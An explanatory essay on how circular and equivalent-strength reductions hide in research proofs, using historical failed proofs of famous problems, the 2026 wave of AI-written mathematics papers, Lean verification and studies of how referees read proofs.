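# Detecting circular and equivalent-strength reductions in AI-generated research arguments

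## What circular and equivalent-strength arguments are

A research argument, such as a mathematical proof, can be correct at every step and still establish nothing new if one of its assumptions restates the conclusion or is just as hard to prove. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed this fault as "begging the question", and referees of mathematical papers look for it in claimed solutions to famous problems. It matters more now that AI systems write proofs and papers faster than people can read them.

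Here is a small case.

1. For every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are two primes at equal distances on either side of n (the distance may be zero).
2. Two numbers at equal distances on either side of n add up to 2n.
3. Therefore every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes.

Line 3 is Goldbach's conjecture, and it follows validly from lines 1 and 2. Line 2 is basic arithmetic, but line 1 is the conjecture in another form. If primes p and q sum to 2n, then n lies halfway between them, so line 3 also implies line 1. The argument therefore gives a reader who doubts the conjecture no reason to accept it.

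### The terms

A *premise* is anything an argument uses without proving it. Premises include explicit assumptions, theorems from other people's papers, properties built into definitions, and steps the author calls obvious. A *conditional result* is a proved statement of the form "if H then C", where H itself has not been proved.

An argument is *circular* when one of its premises is its own conclusion or a claim whose proof depends on that conclusion. The circle can span many pages, as when a lemma on page 4 rests on a theorem on page 30 whose proof uses the lemma.

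An *equivalent-strength reduction* derives its conclusion from an unproved premise that itself follows from the conclusion by standard means, so the problem remains as hard as before. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, can be derived from the claim that every whole number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Adding 2 to an even number from 4 upwards gives an even number that is at least 6, which by the premise is the sum of three primes. The three cannot all be odd, because their sum is even, so one of them is 2 and the original number is the sum of the other two. The converse is just as easy to derive. Given Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 5 is 2 plus a sum of two primes, and every odd number greater than 5 is 3 plus a sum of two primes. Goldbach's own letter had roughly the three-prime version (he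 counted 1 as a prime), and the two-prime version comes from Euler's reply. Euler wrote that he was certain of it but could not prove it.

That definition needs the words "by standard means" because any two proved theorems are trivially equivalent. One can derive either from the other by ignoring the premise and repeating the known proof. Equivalence is therefore interesting only relative to a set of accepted facts, and choosing that set is a delicate part of any test.

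Circularity and equivalent strength are different from ordinary mistakes such as false steps, gaps and false premises. A false step is a line that does not follow from the lines before it, as when the author divides by a quantity that may be zero. A gap is a line that may follow, but the author has not shown how. A single counterexample can expose a false premise. The three-line argument has no false step and no gap. Computers have confirmed line 3 for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and therefore line 1 for every n up to 2 × 10¹⁸, so a reviewer will probably not find a counterexample. Some gaps do conceal one of the two faults, because the claim behind an "it is easy to see" sometimes turns out to be the theorem itself when it is written out in full.

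### Why validity is not enough

Circular and equivalent-strength arguments can be logically valid. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and "A, therefore A" meets this definition.

Gautreau (2026), in *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension*, describes a circular proof that pupils aged 12 and 13 were asked to judge. The proof is meant to show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. It takes a triangle ABC with AB = AC and draws the segment AO that halves the angle at A. It then lists three equalities: AB equals AC, the two halves of the angle at A are equal, and the angles at B and C are equal. From these it correctly deduces that the triangles ABO and ACO are congruent, and therefore that the angles at B and C are equal, which was already on the list. According to Gautreau,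 the reasoning is valid but proves a different statement, that if a triangle is isosceles *and its base angles are equal*, then its base angles are equal. A reader can find the fault only by comparing the proof with the statement it should have proved and noticing the extra assumption. The proof can be repaired by replacing the equality of the angles at B and C with the fact that the two triangles share the side AO, which is enough to show they are congruent. In one group of three, a pupil spotted the circle within a minute and compared it to needing a hammer to make a hammer, while another defended the proof through forty minutes of discussion.

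Such arguments can be valid, and one account locates their fault in the wording. Palomar College's *Petitio Principii (Begging the Question)*, a teaching page, describes a conclusion that merely rewords the premises, and Lander University's *Petitio Principii* describes a premise equivalent to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately: unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be free to say anything. On this account, a reviewer can find the fault by comparing the premise with the conclusion. That works for the three-line argument but less well for the three-prime reduction, where nobody would call the two statements synonyms.

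On the rival account, an argument begs the question when nobody could have reason to accept one of its premises without already accepting the conclusion. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) distinguishes an objective version, which depends on how the propositions support one another, from a subjective version, which depends on what a particular person believes and why. Biro (*In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation*, 2006) prefers the objective version. That seems right for proofs, because a referee wants to know whether the premise can be established without assuming the conclusion, not how confident a particular reader feels about the premise.

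Some cases support the subjective version. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) discusses Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's criterion, under which a question-begging argument can still be reasonable when its addressee has independent reasons for the premises, has failed to reason from them, and holds a view of the conclusion for bad reasons. Such an argument reminds people of what they already have grounds to believe. That may be useful in conversation, but it is a poor excuse in a paper, because an author who has independent grounds for a premise can write them down.

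Another dissenter, Kent Wilson, argued in 1988 that no account of circular arguments in terms of reasons for belief could be adequate. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) explains that part of his case is that philosophers make too much of the assumption that an argument should prove its conclusion. That may be true of arguments in general, but a proof is meant to prove its conclusion. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists belief unless compelled. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), from Proofs and Prompts, applies this picture to mathematical practice. The fallacy's Latin name, *petitio principii*, fits the picture because a prover who argues in a circle asks the sceptic to grant the point in dispute.

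An old objection is that every valid argument seems to beg the question, because its conclusion is in some sense already in the premises. Otherwise, the premises could be true and the conclusion false. John Stuart Mill raised a similar objection to the syllogism in 1843, asking how anyone could be sure that all men are mortal without being sure of it for each man.

The reply is that this kind of containment is a relation between statements and doesn't determine what anyone has reason to believe. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs little more than the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Someone can know that fact, and how to prove it, without any idea whether the primes run out. The proof multiplies any finite list of primes together and adds 1, which gives a number with a prime factor not on the list, so the reader learns something new. In the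 Goldbach argument, nobody has such independent knowledge of line 1. This reply does make the fault depend partly on the state of knowledge, since a premise as strong as the conclusion stops being a defect once someone proves it by another route.

### When a reduction is progress

An argument that rests on something unproved is not necessarily suspect. Mathematicians often reduce one open problem to another, and some of these reductions are great achievements. The best-known example involves Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for exponents n greater than 2.

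In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey proposed using a hypothetical solution to Fermat's equation with prime exponent p to build the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). This is an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve that number theorists had already studied for other reasons. Frey suspected that it would violate the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which states that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is *modular*, meaning that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with unusually many symmetries. Kenneth Ribet proved this in 1986 by showing that if the curve were modular, there would have to be a nonzero cusp form (a kind of modular form) of weight 2 and level 2, and there are none. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore give a counterexample to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture.

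Ribet had proved that if the conjecture on elliptic curves holds, so does Fermat's Last Theorem. After hearing of this result, Andrew Wiles set out to prove the conjecture. He needed to prove it only for semistable curves, a restricted class that includes Frey's curve. Wiles announced a proof for that class in 1993, repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor, and published it in 1995.

Ribet's reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to the modularity of elliptic curves was progress, unlike the three-prime reduction, partly because its premise was much stronger than its conclusion. Nobody knows how to derive modularity from Fermat's Last Theorem. A stronger claim can be easier to prove if there are tools for it, and elliptic curves and modular forms each had a developed theory. The evidence for the modularity conjecture also didn't depend on Fermat's Last Theorem. Many specialists still thought the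 conjecture was out of reach. Had Wiles failed, Ribet's theorem would still have been a true and surprising link between two open problems, because Ribet claimed only that the conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem.

Even an equivalence can be worth publishing if it is stated as a conditional, because restating an old problem sometimes suggests a new way to solve it. It is a mistake, though, to leave out the condition and present the reduction as a proof.

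### AI research agents, proof assistants and the October 2026 release

An *AI research agent* is an AI system that works through many steps on a research problem and writes up the result with little human direction. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying degrees of autonomy. OpenAI, which tried all ten with an internal model, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". This is partly because an agent's write-up reads much like any other paper, and a phrase such as "by standard arguments" can stand in for a routine step or the entire difficulty.

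A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code, and which checks every step. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, decides whether to accept a proof. The most important proof assistant here is Lean, whose users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems reviewed by experts. These tools can now handle very long proofs. *Paper2Lean* (2026) mentions a complete Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in 2026. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a Lean file that compiles as giving its reader a proof that the kernel has checked against a definite formal proposition. This is much stronger assurance than a referee's word, but the kernel will also, correctly, accept a file that takes A as a hypothesis and concludes A. Someone also has to decide whether the formal proposition is the one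 in the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) identifies this task as the next bottleneck now that Lean code is getting easier to produce.

The size of the reviewing problem became clear on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

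About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The rest had only prose proofs, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Some did have issues. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. A patient line-by-line reading will find a sign error, because it is a false step, but can miss a premise that hides the whole problem.

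Mathematicians were awed and dismayed, often at once. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that it would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the release one of the biggest days in mathematical history and said that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about the limits of approximate computation. She needed AI help to read the paper that proves it. She complained to Aaronson, among other things, that the paper invokes earlier work without discussing why that work can apply despite known impossibility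 results. The proof has a Lean certificate, so her complaint does not put the theorem in doubt. In a paper without one, the same omission would be a reason to look for a hidden premise. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage in which a senior colleague of Melissa Lee of Monash University said of another paper that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

Others objected to how little OpenAI had disclosed. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing of the procedure or the failure rate. The repository does give a figure relevant to the failure rate, 372 families out of some 4,000 problems, or about one in eleven. Marcus's complaint about the procedure was better founded, because Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the results, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts at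 those ten.

A reviewer may have to look outside a paper to find its premises. One manuscript in the release argues, in a 62-page proof, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in rational numbers. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. Until someone confirms them, the result is conditional. Leech and colleagues report no circularity among the three manuscripts, but a circular argument can span several papers just as it can span several lemmas, and a referee who received only one of the papers could not detect it.

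## What failed proofs of famous problems had assumed

Most failed proofs of famous problems were not circular. Some rested on a false premise, and others used reasoning that would also have proved false statements. In a few, the author left unproved a step about as hard as the problem itself. Of the cases below, these come closest to equivalent-strength reductions.

Claims about famous problems attract many expert readers, so their faults tend to be exposed quickly and publicly. Faults in other work can last for decades. A catalogue of errors kept by the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein includes a 1970 argument in which the mathematician Baker implicitly settled a question about functions of a complex variable. Later papers generalised and reused the argument. Julien Duval noticed the flaw only shortly before Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith wrote about it in 2018.

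### False premises

On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. For an odd exponent n, he split the left side of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ into n factors, using a complex number ζ whose nth power is 1:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζⁿ⁻¹y)

The product is zⁿ, an nth power. Lamé argued that if the factors have no common divisor, each of them must also be an nth power. He planned to use this to construct smaller and smaller solutions until he reached a contradiction.

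If two ordinary whole numbers share no divisor except 1 and their product is a square, then both are squares, as with 4 × 9 = 36. This holds because a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Lamé assumed that numbers built from ζ also have this property, called unique factorisation, but many number systems lack it. For example, among numbers of the form a + b√−5, both 3 × 3 and (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) equal 9. The factors 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 have no common divisor except 1 and −1, and their product is a square, but neither is a square.

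Joseph Liouville objected at the same meeting that Lamé would first have to prove unique factorisation. Two weeks later Pierre Wantzel claimed to have proved it, but he had worked out only the smallest exponents and wrote that the rest was easy to see. On 24 May, twelve weeks after the meeting, Liouville read the Academy a letter from Ernst Kummer, who had shown in print three years earlier that unique factorisation can fail. The smallest prime exponent for which it fails is 23.

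Lamé's argument was not circular, because Fermat's Last Theorem does not imply the unique factorisation he assumed. For exponent 23, unique factorisation fails but the theorem is true, as Kummer soon proved. Kummer also rescued much of the approach by replacing unique factorisation with a weaker condition, which holds for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

A premise can also be so strong that it is false even though the conclusion is true. Louis de Branges of Purdue University spent decades working on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers. He was a serious contender because in 1984 he had proved the Bieberbach conjecture, another famous problem, after many colleagues had doubted him.

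In papers published between 1986 and 1994, de Branges attached to certain functions a *Hilbert space*, a space, usually with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. He proved that if a particular quantity computed in this space is never negative, then all the zeros of the function lie on one line. For a function built from the zeta function, this condition would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but he still had to prove that the condition held.

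In a 1998 preprint, twelve years after de Branges's first paper on this approach, Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li, a former student of his, showed that the condition fails for the zeta function. They published the result in 2000, in *A note on some positivity conditions related to zeta and L-functions*. A proof checked in Lean established in November 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the condition was strictly stronger than the conclusion. Nobody knew that in 1998, but the objection did not depend on it, because a false condition cannot support a proof even when the conclusion is true. De Branges announced a full proof in 2004 and kept revising it. Conrey and Li had examined only the earlier papers, so their result does not by itself rule out the later versions, but few mathematicians were willing to study the later ones.

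An equivalent-strength premise can also be false, in which case the conclusion is false too. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point, is a nonzero constant. In 1982 Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that the conjecture in all dimensions follows from the case of maps of degree three. That case is itself part of the conjecture, so a proof that assumed it would have been an equivalent-strength reduction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later posted a three-dimensional counterexample on social media. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that his map has constant determinant −2 but sends several points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. The conjecture is therefore false in every dimension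 above two, and because the degree-three case implies the conjecture, that case is false too. A reviewer could have spotted the equivalence before the counterexample showed that the premise was false.

### An argument that would prove too much

On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs sent colleagues a manuscript of about a hundred pages claiming that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Within two days the manuscript was circulating online, and a large informal review began on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog. Scott Aaronson expected the proof to fail, and to show this he promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the million-dollar prize for the problem if Deolalikar won it.

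Deolalikar studied k-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy many constraints, each involving k variables. When a random instance has enough constraints, its solutions form many clusters that lie far apart. Deolalikar argued that if an efficient algorithm existed, comparatively few parameters would be enough to describe the whole set of solutions. He concluded that no efficient algorithm could exist, because the clusters ruled out such a description.

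Readers offered XORSAT as a counterexample. Each XORSAT constraint fixes whether the number of true variables in a small group is odd or even. The solutions to random instances form clusters in much the same way. Yet a computer can solve XORSAT quickly by elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, because the constraints are linear equations modulo 2, so clustering alone does not rule out efficient algorithms.

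The objection is attractive because a reader can raise it without finding the faulty line, but it shows only that there must be one. Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic that Deolalikar had used, found a specific fault, which Lipton made public on 12 August. Deolalikar relied on a theorem that a certain logical language can express every efficient computation, but much of his argument applied only to a restricted form of that language, which cannot express them all. Other readers checked the argument against the known barriers to proving that P differs from NP. Deolalikar revised the manuscript but never persuaded the specialists. His proof depended on a false claim about what clustering implies, but that claim did not restate the conclusion.

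AI agents have used the same kind of test on their own work. Anthropic published a log of a session in which its model Claude made a series of failed attempts on the Riemann hypothesis. One instance of Claude coordinated the work and gave each of the others a written brief that required a control case. The control was an Epstein zeta function, which resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. Any argument that applied equally to the control had to be wrong. The log also describes one failed attempt as a reduction stronger than the Riemann hypothesis. Such an argument can pass the control test, since its premise may hold for the zeta function and fail for the control, so someone still has to compare the premise with the conclusion.

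### A disputed step in the abc proof

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common prime factor. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. One exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is 30. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds this product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

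In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that claimed a proof of the abc conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), they refer back to about 500 more pages of his earlier work. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, described "a sense of infinite regress", by which he meant that the references were hard to follow to their end, not that the argument was circular. Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. In a blog discussion in December 2017, Conrad had commented that everyone vouching for the proof belonged to Mochizuki's circle, and that nobody else was willing to express confidence in it even off the record.

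The dispute came to centre on Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, an inequality from which the fourth paper derives the abc conjecture through calculations the critics have not disputed. Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the corollary with Mochizuki. Their written objection became public that September, six years after the papers appeared.

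Mochizuki's argument uses many separate copies of familiar objects, including the real numbers, and compares quantities measured in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that such a comparison requires matching up the copies consistently. When they matched them up, certain scaling factors did not cancel. Loosening the inequality enough to absorb these factors would make it too weak to imply anything useful about abc. They concluded that Mochizuki's papers contained no proof and that small changes would not supply one.

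Mochizuki answered that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory into a different one. He said the copies have to stay distinct because the theory tracks what is preserved between them, and that anyone who identifies them will find a contradiction or a triviality. Scholze and Stix replied that they could find nothing in the papers that their simplification destroyed. The disagreement is unusual for mathematics because each side thinks the other has misunderstood something elementary.

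The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though the journal said he took no part in the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle still do not accept the papers as a proof. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has offered a reworked version of the argument, which Mochizuki and Scholze have both rejected. In 2025 Mochizuki wrote favourably about translating the theory into Lean. A complete translation would at least show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from the definitions.

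If Scholze and Stix are right, the proof fails because one step does not follow. Neither side alleges circularity. A cautious reader can still treat Corollary 3.12 as a premise and take from the papers the conditional result that the corollary implies the abc conjecture. The corollary is then at least as strong as the conjecture. It is unclear whether the two are equivalent, since nobody seems to have derived the corollary from abc.

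### A missing step as hard as the problem

In May 2011, Gerhard Opfer of the University of Hamburg released a paper claiming to prove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The flaw in Opfer's proof is much closer to the faults that concern reviewers here.

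The rule can also run backwards. Starting from 1, this gives 2, then 4, 8 and 16. Both 32 and 5 lead to 16, and continuing back from 5 gives 10, then 20 and 3. The numbers form a growing tree, and the Collatz conjecture is equivalent to the claim that this tree contains every positive whole number. It is easy to show that no number appears on two branches, because the forward rule gives each number only one successor, so the whole difficulty is in proving that every number appears.

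Lothar Berg and Günter Meinardus had turned the conjecture into a question about the solutions of certain functional equations, which Opfer tried to answer. He arranged numbers in levels and asserted on page 11 that the levels together contain every even number from 6 upwards exactly once. Like the assertion that the backward tree contains every number, this assumes that a step-by-step construction eventually reaches every number, although his levels were not simply that tree. Readers questioned the claim online. On 17 June, about six weeks after the date on the paper, Opfer added a note in which he called the reasoning on page 11 incomplete and withdrew his claim to have proved the conjecture.

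Strictly speaking, this was a gap, because Opfer gave an argument for his assertion and it fell short. If he had listed the assertion as a premise instead, the paper would have been close to an equivalent-strength reduction, because that premise would have contained almost all the difficulty of the Collatz problem. The rest of the paper could be correct without bringing a proof any nearer. Mathematicians who tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate often ended up in the same position, relying on a plausible-looking premise that was equivalent to the postulate.

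### Masullo's draft on the generalised Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis extends the statement about zeros from the zeta function to a large family of similar functions called L-functions. A few hours earlier Alpöge had released a Lean proof, found with Claude, that covers part of what Masullo claimed. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking the Lean proof and finding no error.

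Masullo had used no AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Conrad had been studying the proof for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it. Vakil now asked readers to check the proof quickly and fill any small gaps.

About eight hours later he added an update saying that several people had written to him about problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (quoted in Torres, *No. 035*, 2026). Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

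The most detailed public account of what was wrong is APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese technology article published the next day. It is unclear whether its list matches the one Vakil received. Masullo's argument builds on a formula of André Weil's that equates a sum over the primes with a sum over the zeros of an L-function. In 1998 Alain Connes recast it as a *trace formula*, which comes from computing the infinite counterpart of the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries in two ways. Connes could prove his version only for finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo tried to extend it to all of them.

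He did this by cutting the relevant operator into pieces, one prime at a time. All but finitely many primes were supposed to contribute nothing, which would leave the case Connes had already handled. Masullo then measured distances between functions in an unusually coarse way, under which only the zeros in a narrow vertical strip affect the formula. Shrinking the strip would force every zero onto the line with real part 1/2.

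According to APPSO, the step from finitely many primes to all of them is missing. The section that should put the pieces together, perhaps the hardest part of the proof, consists of a heading on page 514 and a footnote that reads "Include section." Masullo also never specifies one of the variables in an earlier theorem, which is meant to show that the remaining primes contribute nothing. Chapter 13, where the trace formula should yield the generalised Riemann hypothesis, is two pages long. One of its theorems reads in full "let F be a number field", with a note to insert the correct statement. Another has only a title, yet Masullo cites a bound from it in Chapter 14.

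APPSO also reports the verdict of a reader on the forum LessWrong who had gone through the draft with AI tools. The reader thought that the first six chapters were largely complete and that the prime-by-prime trace formula might be a real contribution, but that the missing step to all primes was by itself almost equivalent to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. That judgement is plausible, because Connes had presented his own work as reducing the Riemann hypothesis to the trace formula for all primes at once. A proof may pass through a statement equivalent to its conclusion if the author proves that statement. Masullo had not done so in the posted draft, and most of the original difficulty remains after the part he had written out.

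Masullo's draft was therefore incomplete but not circular, with a gap about as large as the problem. He was not hiding the gaps. The Chinese newspaper report 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) says that he and Conrad knew of scattered omissions and had wanted another year to deal with them. Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad as describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", which is much more cautious than Vakil's announcement. By 25 November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was far from ready by Masullo's own account. Rubinstein's readable guide to Alpöge's proof is also unfinished, but it is easier to assess because Rubinstein has reduced the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and says that he has proved none of them outright.

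The eight hours are weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do, because a section with no text is easy to notice without a language model, and there is no public count of how many of the reported problems were real. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) mentions receiving several AI analyses that pointed to "serious" errors in the draft. The blogger doubted the proof for other reasons but did not take the analyses at face value, because ChatGPT often raises grave objections to errors that are easy to fix. The LessWrong reader's observation is more impressive, since it required comparing the missing step with the conclusion.

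Vakil relied heavily on Conrad's judgement in his announcement, and even excellent judges make mistakes. In 1945 Hans Rademacher claimed to have disproved the Riemann hypothesis. Time's *Science as You Were* describes how a journal editor prepared to publish the paper after hearing that Carl Siegel, a leading number theorist, had checked and confirmed the calculations, which were in fact wrong.

| Case | Kind of fault | Time to detection | Check that exposed it |
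|---|---|---|---|
| Lamé, Fermat's Last Theorem (1847) | False premise | Doubt the same day; refutation within 12 weeks | Asking whether a familiar property carries over to new numbers |
| De Branges, Riemann hypothesis (1986–1994) | False premise, stronger than the conclusion | 12 years | Testing the premise on the zeta function itself |
| Deolalikar, P and NP (2010) | False claim that would also make an easy problem hard | Less than a week | Running the argument on XORSAT; expert reading of the logic |
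| Mochizuki, abc conjecture (2012) | Disputed step; critics say it does not follow | 6 years to a full written objection | Simplifying the step and discussing it with its author |
| Opfer, Collatz conjecture (2011) | Gap close in strength to the conclusion | About 6 weeks | Asking why the construction reaches every number |
| Masullo, generalised Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Missing step, reportedly almost equivalent to the conclusion | About 8 hours after posting | AI-assisted reading; comparing the missing step with the conclusion |

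## How referees read a claimed proof and where they look first

Referees seldom read a claimed proof from the first line to the last. They look for the few places where it is most likely to fail and take much of the rest on trust. This works better for finding a false step than for finding a circular argument, because circularity involves two separate parts of the proof, each of which may look harmless.

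### What studies of referees have found

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. Many interviewees began by saying they would not read line by line. They first look for the skeleton of the argument, then separate the steps they could fill in themselves from those they would have no idea how to do. One said that with a well-known question they open a 70-page paper at page 37, because "this is where the action has to be".

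Referees also slow down when a lemma seems too strong, the methods seem too weak for the theorem, or the level of detail suddenly drops. Mistakes that invalidate a result are rare. Referees more often find gaps, and one interviewee described one as "a spot where a miracle happens". The interviewees put the average time for a report at eight to ten hours, and most papers get only one technical referee.

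Smaller studies have found similar results. Line Edslev Andersen asked seven mathematicians how they referee, in interviews that Greiffenhagen summarises. They compared a paper's results with what they already knew and checked in detail mainly what looked surprising. In later work Andersen used the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps, which *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) explains. An *enthymematic* gap is a step the author worked out but omitted. An *untraversed* gap is a step the author never fully verified, and occasionally nobody else has either. Andersen concluded that even the gaps nobody has verified are "quite innocent" in published proofs. That is reassuring about human papers that have passed review, but in an AI agent's paper a reader usually cannot tell which kind of gap the word "standard" refers to.

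Editors do not agree on how much a referee should check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) wrote to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered this question, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted them to check some. On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees checked correctness well. The sample is tiny, but Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber also found, in a survey of 54 mathematicians, that some check every detail while others trust certain authors.

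Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agreed, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One mathematical conference scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.13 for four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. High agreement doesn't show that the referees were right, because two referees who both trust the author will also agree.

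Weber watched eight mathematicians judge short purported proofs and found that they mixed formal reasoning with trying out examples. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked readers' eyes and found that mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than undergraduates did, presumably to work out why each line followed. Checking consecutive lines this way is good for finding gaps but poor for finding circularity, because every line of a circular proof may follow from the ones before it. In 2013 Inglis, Alcock, Mejía-Ramos and Weber reported that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one short calculus argument was valid. Those who accepted it usually kept their view after seeing an objection.

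### Why readers miss a circle

In a French study, Gautreau gave 55 pupils four proofs to judge, including a circular one about isosceles triangles, and analysed the discussion in a group of three pupils and a trainee teacher. Earlier researchers had suggested that pupils accept circular proofs because they have trouble chaining two deductions together. Gautreau thinks pupils accept them because of how they understand assumptions.

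The pupil who defended the proof correctly saw that its last line was the desired conclusion, but she missed that its first line, which says the triangle is isosceles, was an assumption from which the rest had to follow. She treated the equal sides and the equal angles as one fact. When her classmates objected to the premise that the angles were equal, she replied that it was true.

They first pointed out that the conclusion appeared twice, but she saw no harm in repeating something true. They then said that this made everything after the premise pointless. She agreed, but blamed the later lines. Finally, they asked what justified each premise in turn, which is the right question, but it did not persuade her either. A classmate who had rejected the proof suggested fixing it by writing "I think that" before the premise.

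One conversation among schoolchildren is weak evidence about professional referees, but adults can make the same mistake. Most number theorists have believed the Riemann hypothesis without a proof, and a reader who is sure that a statement is true may not question a proof that assumes something equivalent. A referee is safer asking who has proved a premise than whether it is true.

### Aaronson's ten signs

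A reviewer must first decide whether to read a paper at all. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (January 2008), Aaronson asked how to decide this in ten minutes or less. People had asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Three commenters thought it looked good. The preprint's author later retracted the claim, and Aaronson links to an argument that the approach, if sound, would also have implied P = NP.

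Aaronson deliberately chose signs that don't depend on who the author is, which makes them convenient for AI-written papers. But several worked only because people who wrote bad proofs were also bad at imitating mathematicians.

| Aaronson's sign | Use against a fluent AI-written paper |
|---|---|
| 1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system | None; AI models write TeX |
| 2. The authors don't understand the question | Good, if the reviewer checks the exact theorem and not just the introduction |
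| 3. The approach would prove something much stronger, perhaps false | Good |
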